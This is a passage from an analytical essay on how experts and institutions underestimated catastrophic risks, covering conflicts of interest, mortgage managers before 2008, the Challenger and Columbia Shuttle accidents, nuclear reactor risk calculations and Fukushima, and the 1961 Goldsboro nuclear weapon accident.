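In the company valuations by Moore and colleagues, agents who worked for sellers privately gave higher figures than agents who worked for buyers, however they were paid. Another experiment, with 112 people, tested whether personal closeness to the client caused this difference. All the agents received a flat $9. Some never met their client, some sat beside them and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million on average and buyers' agents at $11.3 million, with no significant difference between the three arrangements.

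The agents were poor judges of their own accuracy. Given the option, 57 percent bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 percent of the valuations were that close. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowing it.

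These results do not prove that the agents believed what suited them, because memory could also account for their valuations. The agents had advised their clients before giving their private valuations, so arguments for the client's side may have come to mind more easily, even if the agents did not want any particular answer.

The evidence from professional auditors is weaker still. How often they approved a firm's accounts depended on whom they imagined working for, but the difference in their own valuations was not statistically significant. They may also have been unusually careful, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form told them that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

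A large replication has also weakened the case for cognitive dissonance, on which Akerlof and Dickens built their model. In a classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, those who feel they chose to write it should change their minds more than those who had no choice. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024) and found no significant difference between the two groups. People who chose to argue against their opinion were, however, more favourable to the essay's position afterwards than people who wrote about something neutral. Arguing for a position may therefore make people more favourable to it, but for reasons other than dissonance.

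### What mortgage managers did with their own money

People in these experiments held their roles only briefly, whereas the mortgage managers Cheng and colleagues studied had built careers in the business. The managers' house purchases help distinguish sincere optimism from concealment. A manager who expected a crash could keep selling mortgage securities to earn a bonus, but would gain nothing at work by buying a second house.

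Cheng and colleagues drew 400 managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006 and used public records to trace every home they had owned. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. In 2005, managers who owned homes bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 owners, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. The managers were no more likely than either group to sell homes between 2004 and 2006.

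Cheng and colleagues measured how well the trades turned out by comparing each person's returns from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping their original homes. The managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts on this measure. They also did 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance.

Differences among the managers are harder to reconcile with concealment. Managers who issued mortgage securities had the best chance of knowing what was in them, yet they did 6 points worse than managers who invested in them. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis did worse than those at the firms that came through it best. Managers also outbought analysts by a wider margin in Southern California than around New York, although California had the larger bubble.

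A manager who saw a small chance of a crash might still have bought a house, planning to leave the lender with the loss. Such a buyer would borrow as much as possible, or buy in a state where lenders cannot easily pursue a borrower's other assets. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of either, and the typical loan stayed at about 80 percent of the purchase price throughout the boom.

The purchases show that managers did not widely expect an imminent crash, but some may still have thought one possible. A manager who put the chance of a crash at 10 percent could sensibly buy a house if prices seemed likely to rise otherwise. The managers were also unlikely to have subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) themselves, so their purchases are not evidence of what they thought of those loans. Some may have considered the loans they sold "garbage", as the traders called them in emails,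 while believing that the housing market as a whole was sound.

The study also cannot show whether mortgage finance attracted optimists or made people optimistic. Cheng and colleagues allow that even a fully rational reader of the available information might have missed the bubble. Their preliminary 2012 draft contains some evidence against this, since real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. They describe the lawyers as a sophisticated outside group, although many of the lawyers presumably also earned more when the property market was busy.

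## How repeated success lowers the estimate: the Space Shuttle

The mortgage managers bought houses after years of rising prices. Similarly, managers at NASA, the US space agency, launched the Space Shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after 24 Shuttle flights without losing a crew. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

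### Where the two estimates came from

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

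Past flights gave some support to the engineers' figure. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out. He thought special care over parts and inspection could bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the chance of a booster failure on any flight.

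NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote in 1985, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said they relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities, but this does not explain why NASA's own engineers judged the risk to be so much higher.

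Estimates for the main engines were just as far apart. NASA management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to that management, put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were much more optimistic than Marshall's, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers.

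NASA had once calculated such risks more formally. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the predictions for the Apollo moon programme were so appalling that management ended the analysis to avoid alarming the public. The Shuttle's designers therefore accepted a high risk that nobody had measured. The title is an overstatement, however, because engineers found the fault that destroyed Challenger in a test nine years before the accident, without any such analysis.

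### How damage became acceptable

The shuttle's boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. But in a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts in *An Accident Rooted in History*. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved there was a serious problem, and the design stayed the same.

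In November 1981, on the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. A year later, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

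Before each flight, NASA held a series of readiness reviews that ended at headquarters. The commission's appendix *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* traces what the reviewers heard about the damage:

| Launch | Deepest erosion of a main ring (inches) | What a later headquarters review heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 | Nothing before the next flight |
| February 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
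| August 1984 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| January 1985 | 0.038, with soot beyond the ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 (second launch) | 0.171 | Problem "closed" |
| August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| November 1985 | 0.039 | No flight anomalies |

In 1984, the judgment that O-ring erosion was "acceptable" was based on a calculation. Thiokol estimated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches. But the erosion formula was a curve fitted to measurements, and Feynman noted that some of these were twice as high as the curve.

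Officials also argued that they had a safety factor of three, because gas had burned into a ring only a third as deep as the cut that made one fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

In April 1985, the joint between a booster and its nozzle suffered nearly twice the supposed maximum damage, and the main ring there had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

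NASA's remedy was to test the nozzle joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which could reveal leaks that the putty shielding the rings might hide at low pressure. But the test also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage or escaping gas in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent.

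By late 1985, reviewers were comparing new damage with earlier damage instead of with the design, which allowed none. Each flight that landed safely despite damage widened the range of damage they considered normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from the design standard because nothing has gone wrong yet.

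The reasoning was partly sound, since surviving slight erosion ten times is evidence that an O-ring can survive slight erosion. The mistake was to treat this record as evidence about deeper erosion or colder weather when nobody understood why the damage varied.

Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines' turbine blades. At first, NASA would certify a part for a given time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. When a blade cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit for all such blades became 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. NASA then counted a blade as failed only if it broke, and none had broken.

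Feynman saw no decline in standards for the Shuttle's flight software, however. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated every error it found as very serious. NASA could evidently keep to its rules here, even under the same schedule. The group's independence may explain this, although software testers could also find faults without risking a flight.

### What 24 safe flights could show

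If the flights were independent and the risk was constant, the chance of 24 flights without a loss under each estimate is

$$0.99^{24} \approx 0.79 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99999^{24} \approx 0.9998$$

The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should have ended up 56 percent confident in the managers' figure. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record ruled out only risks above about 12 percent per flight.

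The loss on flight 25 was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure. Taken together, the 25 flights favour it by a factor of

$$\frac{0.99^{24}\times 0.01}{0.99999^{24}\times 0.00001} \approx 786$$

Even a manager who had started out 99 percent sure that the risk was 1 in 100,000 should now have given that estimate only an 11 percent chance of being right.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it was retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle, or about one in 68. If the risk of loss were constant, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about 39 percent at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at 1 in 100,000.

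Counting only losses also ignores most of the evidence. Feynman pointed out that if the risk is not tiny, flights will show problems and near failures long before a disaster. The O-ring damage was one such problem, and it was related to temperature. The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern, because they ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit.

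Before Challenger's launch, those who compared joint damage with temperature left out the flights without damage. When the Presidential Commission included them, it found damage in the joints between booster segments on all four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. But Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees, far colder than on any previous flight.

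### Near misses and the loss of Columbia

Dillon and Tinsley tested how people judge a decision that ends well only by luck in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, narrowly avoided failure or failed. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, while ratings after a failure differed significantly. A manager who takes a dangerous shortcut and avoids failure by luck can therefore expect about as much credit as a careful one.

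In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier course than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their calculated probability of failure. If the same happens in a real organisation, its members can become more willing to fly while its official estimate stays the same. The missions in these experiments were imaginary, with no lives or careers at stake, but the participants included NASA staff.

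After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure probabilities of a system's parts to estimate how often the whole system will fail. According to Jones's *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, the agency later deliberately dismantled traditional reliability engineering during a drive for "faster, better, cheaper" missions.

The Shuttle then flew 87 times without a loss. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of this was about 42 percent, so the record was again weak evidence of safety. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

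The design requirements did not allow the Shuttle's external tank to shed foam, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it had done so on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which there were pictures. Because the Shuttle had always returned safely after foam strikes, managers had come to treat them as damage to repair between flights. Three months before the Columbia accident, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster, and NASA kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing.

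People can still learn from near misses. Design World, an engineering magazine, describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, co-authored by a researcher named Madsen. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of other goals, such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance.

NASA's official figure also became much more realistic. Broad (2005) reported in The New York Times that the agency put the risk of the next flight after the Columbia accident at about 1 in 100, more than twice its estimate from before the accident. The earlier estimate was too low, but still far higher than 1 in 100,000.

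### Did the managers know?

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have stated a lower risk than they believed, to assure the government of success and keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the low figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

There is evidence for the first. In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, Jones describes the Shuttle as an extreme case of a project whose advocates exaggerated its performance and underestimated its costs. The 1985 document that called success "necessarily" near certain was a safety analysis for missions carrying plutonium. A high risk estimate would presumably have made those missions harder to approve.

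Headquarters also received some plainly incomplete information. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing that linked the O-ring damage to cold weather became a single page that did not mention temperature. In December, headquarters was told that the previous flight had no anomalies, although a lower-level review had discussed its damaged rings nine days earlier. The same month, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while a team was still trying to solve it. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the request told the commission he did it "because I was asked to."

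But Mulloy does not seem to have been trying to hide the problem. After the cold flight in January 1985, he sent an urgent message demanding a full history of the erosion, and in August he and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed briefing. The briefing recommended faster work on the seals but called the existing design safe to fly. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program."

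*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's verdict: managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Knowing about a hazard is a different charge from failing to recognise it. The people who made the final decision to launch knew even less. According to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the commission's report, they were unaware of the recent O-ring problems and of the objections that Roger Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers had raised the night before.

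Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that both they and the engineers had accepted the erosion one flight at a time. She rejected the theory that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Her account fits the years up to 1984 well, when Thiokol's engineers supplied many of the arguments for flying, but fits 1985 less well, when some of those engineers wrote alarmed memos and their warnings were weakened as they were passed up. Most plausibly, the senior managers sincerely believed an estimate of the risk that was far too low, partly because the people below them had filtered out the bad news.

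The engineers' figure may also have been too low. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin applied their latest risk model to the early flights and estimated that the risk on each flight up to Challenger was about 1 in 10. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights was only 8 percent. But a first loss on flight 25 is about equally likely whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so the record up to Challenger does not show which figure is closer.

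The model includes hazards that people recognised only after the two accidents, such as the danger from foam. Ignorance shared across NASA could therefore explain why the engineers' estimate was ten times too low, but not why the managers' estimate was a thousand times lower than the engineers'.

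## Reactor accident probabilities calculated by the nuclear industry

NASA's managers never properly explained how they arrived at 1 in 100,000, but nuclear engineers have published their calculations at length. The accident they fear most is a core melt. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release radioactive material. Many calculations use the slightly broader term "core damage". Core melts are too rare for engineers to estimate from past accidents how often a given design fails, so they rely on probabilistic risk assessment, the method NASA adopted after Challenger.

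### How the calculation works

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years. Its emergency generators fail 1 time in 100, a steam-driven backup pump fails 1 time in 20, and if both fail, the staff fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. With these invented numbers, the tree has four branches:

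| After the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00095 | Safe |
| Both fail, staff restore power | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.000045 | Safe |
| All three fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.000005 | Melts |

The last branch gives a core melt once in 200,000 years. Analysts do the same for every other starting event they can think of and add up the results. They get the failure rate of each safeguard from a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the parts that could cause it. If a plant has two generators and each fails 1 time in 10, both will fail 1 time in 100, provided the failures are independent.

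The weak point is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several of them. If a flood once in 10,000 years cuts the grid connection, floods the generators and the pump, and keeps the staff from restoring power, the frequency of a core melt rises from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 9,500 per year. Better generators would hardly reduce it.

Leaving out a path to an accident always makes the total probability too low. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a defence of the method by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a French study from around 1990, which showed that core damage could be about as likely in some shutdown conditions as at full power. American regulators then commissioned their own studies of shutdown accidents. Other errors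 make the total too high. For instance, experts' early guesses at how often accidents would start were higher than the rates in later operating data.

People are especially hard to model because they both cause accidents and stop them. In March 1975, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves and were relying on a small pump meant for another purpose, but the staff repaired the valves in time. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that human intervention had saved the reactor. A calculation that leaves out the operators' ability to improvise will overestimate the risk.

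They also criticised an official analysis of the fire, which treated the failure of the last four valves as random and put the chance of an earlier failure at 63 percent. The valves actually failed because they had run out of compressed air. By the analysis's reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a 1 in 7 chance of going 500 miles on the next.

### Early estimates in the United States

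The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. In 1957 the AEC published its first major accident study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out the study while Congress was considering a law to limit the industry's liability. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage.

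*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Wellock is the historian of the NRC, the AEC's successor, and his account is often unflattering to the AEC.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, with up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped that low probabilities would put this in context and obtained two sets of estimates. A contractor working from limited operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The other set, based partly on judgment, ranged from once in 100 million reactor-years to once in 10 quadrillion.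 The highest and lowest figures differed by a factor of 20 trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff called the estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

Reactor manufacturers also claimed that accidents were extremely unlikely. Around 1970, regulators worried that a reactor might fail to shut down during a routine disturbance. General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. All four American manufacturers said the accident was not credible, although the same defect had already disabled the shutdown relays in a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

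### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired MIT engineering professor Norman Rasmussen to direct the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Wellock shows that the agency's leaders wanted reassurance. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740, and Commissioner James Ramey quipped that he would oppose the study if it showed a single death. Ramey agreed to go ahead in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at 1 in a million per year.

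The August 1974 draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) put the chance of any core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. This figure includes milder accidents, so it isn't directly comparable with the rough estimate, but it was far higher than regulators had expected. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk. The NRC's final version (1975) gave 1 in 20,000. The sponsor did not just get the number it wanted, which is some evidence that a detailed calculation can limit wishful thinking.

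The summary was much more reassuring. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years, as often as a meteor would kill that many in an American population centre. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year, the study predicted fewer than ten early deaths, but also 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. The charts omitted these cancers, which would total thousands of cases.

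Critics complained to Congress, and in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group called the study honest and its method sound. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the study greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because the study could not properly quantify common-cause failures. The group also found that the summary described the study poorly.

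In January 1979, the NRC's commissioners issued a policy statement withdrawing any endorsement of the study's summary. They no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable, although the agency had praised the study in 1975 as "soundly based and impressive work". They still supported wider use of its method.

About ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and the operators misread the situation, so the accident combined a small leak with human error. WASH-1400 had identified both as major risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

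The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, disagreed with the reviewers about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400 probably overstated the risk, and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. Even after the Three Mile Island accident, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, also titled *WASH-1400*, argued that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

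### Counting core melts

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. The physicist Suvrat Raju divided this by the number of core melts in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). The count included Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three reactors at Fukushima (2011). The answer depends on what one counts:

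| What Raju counted | Number | One per how many reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors with a core melt | 8 | 1,906 |
| Accidents with a core melt | 6 | 2,541 |
| Reactors with a large release | 5 | 3,049 |
| Accidents with a large release | 3 | 5,082 |

Counting each reactor separately is right for estimating how many reactors will melt down, but the three at Fukushima failed because of one tsunami, so they are not independent evidence about the failure rate. Three Mile Island's place among the large releases is also debatable, since its containment building held most of the radioactive material. Counting Fukushima once and excluding Three Mile Island leaves two large releases, or one per 7,600 reactor-years.

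Other published estimates fall in the same range. Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues collected estimates ranging from about 1 in 500 for one family of boiling-water reactors to 1 in 10,000 for American reactors at inland sites.

Manufacturers' figures are far lower. Areva calculated 1 in 1.4 million per year for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, and a former head of the country's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident in India at "1-in-infinity". Raju concluded that the world's accident record almost completely rules out frequencies this low, even if safety had improved exponentially.

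Across the fleet as a whole, reactor cores had clearly melted far more often than once per million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of even one core melt in 15,247 reactor-years would have been only 1.5 percent. But the manufacturers made their claims about new designs, and no EPR or AP1000 had yet operated. The fleet's record is therefore a good reason to doubt a very low figure for a new model, but not a direct test of it.

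Siu and colleagues object more broadly that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical, when their designs and sites differ and owners have improved them after accidents and risk studies. They report calculations for 61 existing American reactors that put the average risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. American water-cooled reactors had one core melt in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true risk was 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one core melt in that many reactor-years was about 17 percent, so the American record does not refute the calculations. It hardly confirms them either, because one accident is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250.

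The worldwide record is more informative. Its six accidents give a 95 percent interval for the accident rate of about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 1,200 per reactor-year. If every reactor had had a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of six or more accidents would have been about 1 in 7,000. However, nobody calculated the 1 in 20,000 figure for Chernobyl or for the old gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent.

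Evidence on whether reactors have become safer is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which uses a larger dataset and measures severity by cost, finds that accidents have become less frequent. It still estimates a 50 percent chance of an event as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. With 388 reactors running, this implies one such event per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years.

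Raju also argues that the industry's insistence on legal limits to its liability shows it does not believe its own numbers. If an accident would cost $7 billion, as in WASH-740, and each reactor had a 1 in a million chance of one per year, covering the expected loss would cost only $7,000 a year per reactor. This is suggestive, but a company may refuse even a tiny chance of bankruptcy, and insurers dislike risks they cannot spread, so we cannot infer from the demand for protection what probability the companies had in mind.

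### What TEPCO calculated before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's grid connection, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup power systems. Raju uses the site's 13 emergency generators to show how wrong it can be to assume that failures are independent. If each generator had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of twelve failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion, but the tsunami disabled all but one. Analysts had long known that a single event could cause many failures, and Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis as a common cause in 1978.

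The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also knew of the danger at this site. In 2008 its engineers used a government panel's view of where large earthquakes could occur to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the plant officially assumed a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. Sakae Muto, an executive, asked a civil engineering society to study the method further instead of ordering new defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami reached a similar height.

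In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

TEPCO's executives said they had considered the calculation tentative and based on a disputed hypothesis. Japanese courts acquitted them of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the last acquittals in 2025, so it is unclear whether they privately expected such a tsunami. But they had a strong reason to want another study, since a seawall would have cost money immediately and might have led local residents to demand a shutdown.

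### Whether each accident was a special case

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that nuclear experts protect their calculations by explaining each accident away. They say that the calculation did not fail, the reactor was unlike others, people broke the rules, or engineers have since fixed the problem. They treat Chernobyl as a Soviet accident and Fukushima as a failure of Japanese regulation. If experts discount every accident for such reasons, no number of accidents can show that the calculations were wrong.

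Defenders reply that these differences are real. Chernobyl's design had an instability that Western reactors lacked, and no full containment building. Repairs after an accident should also lower the risk. But people can find something unusual about any reactor after it has melted, so a fairer test is whether experts identified the flaw beforehand and whether reactors without it then have fewer accidents. From 2013 to 2024, the world's reactors ran for roughly another 5,000 reactor-years without a core melt. At Raju's rate of one accident per 2,541 reactor-years, the chance of no melt in that time was about 14 percent, so the record is weak evidence of improvement.

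Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. This supports the claim that nuclear power is relatively safe, but it does not show that the industry calculated the frequency of accidents correctly. Most core melts kill few people or none, so the death toll can be low even if core melts happen much more often than the industry predicted.

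### The independence of the US regulator

The NRC has to check the probabilities that companies submit, and it has come under more political control since 2025. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review. In May, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the executive order as an order to refocus on encouraging nuclear development. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June.

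A year later the Supreme Court gave the president new power over independent agencies. Critics say he could use it against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

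In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh, according to which the rewrite covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The letter supports efficient rules but questions whether the NRC has assessed their combined effect on safety and independent oversight. One proposal would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

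Faster licensing doesn't necessarily make reactors less safe, because some of the old rules may have been expensive and prevented little harm. Formal independence also doesn't guarantee honest estimates. Hanauer rejected General Electric's figures while working for an agency that promoted nuclear power, but that agency also withheld its own alarming study for years.

The first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors in their applications. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC will evaluate each project independently.

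## Secrecy about accidents with nuclear weapons

The US military and the Atomic Energy Commission largely decided for themselves what outsiders could learn about accidents with nuclear weapons. By contrast, a company that wants to run a civilian reactor must show its safety calculations to a regulator, and critics can often read them too. The power to classify information lets an institution hold one estimate of a risk and publish another, because outsiders cannot compare the two.

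Secrecy can also lead an institution to underestimate the risk itself. In 1959 Carl Carlson studied weapon safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American bombs. He had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services and recommended that the Defense Department report every accident to the commission, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). William Stevens, who became head of a new weapon safety department at Sandia in 1968, did not think accidents were a grave threat until he read the accident reports, according to *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*.

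### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew members died. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air in case of a surprise Soviet attack. Each bomb had a yield of nearly 4 megatons, around 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

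To use this type of bomb, the crew had to pull out pins that kept its power generator off, and send a 28-volt signal that turned a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". The rest of the firing sequence was automatic once the bomb fell. At Goldsboro the twisting of the aircraft pulled the pins out of both bombs:

| Part of the firing sequence | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Pins holding the generator off | Came out | Came out |
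| Generator and low-voltage battery | Started | Started |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Still running at impact |
| High-voltage battery for the detonators | Started | Did not start |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed on "safe" | On "safe" until impact |

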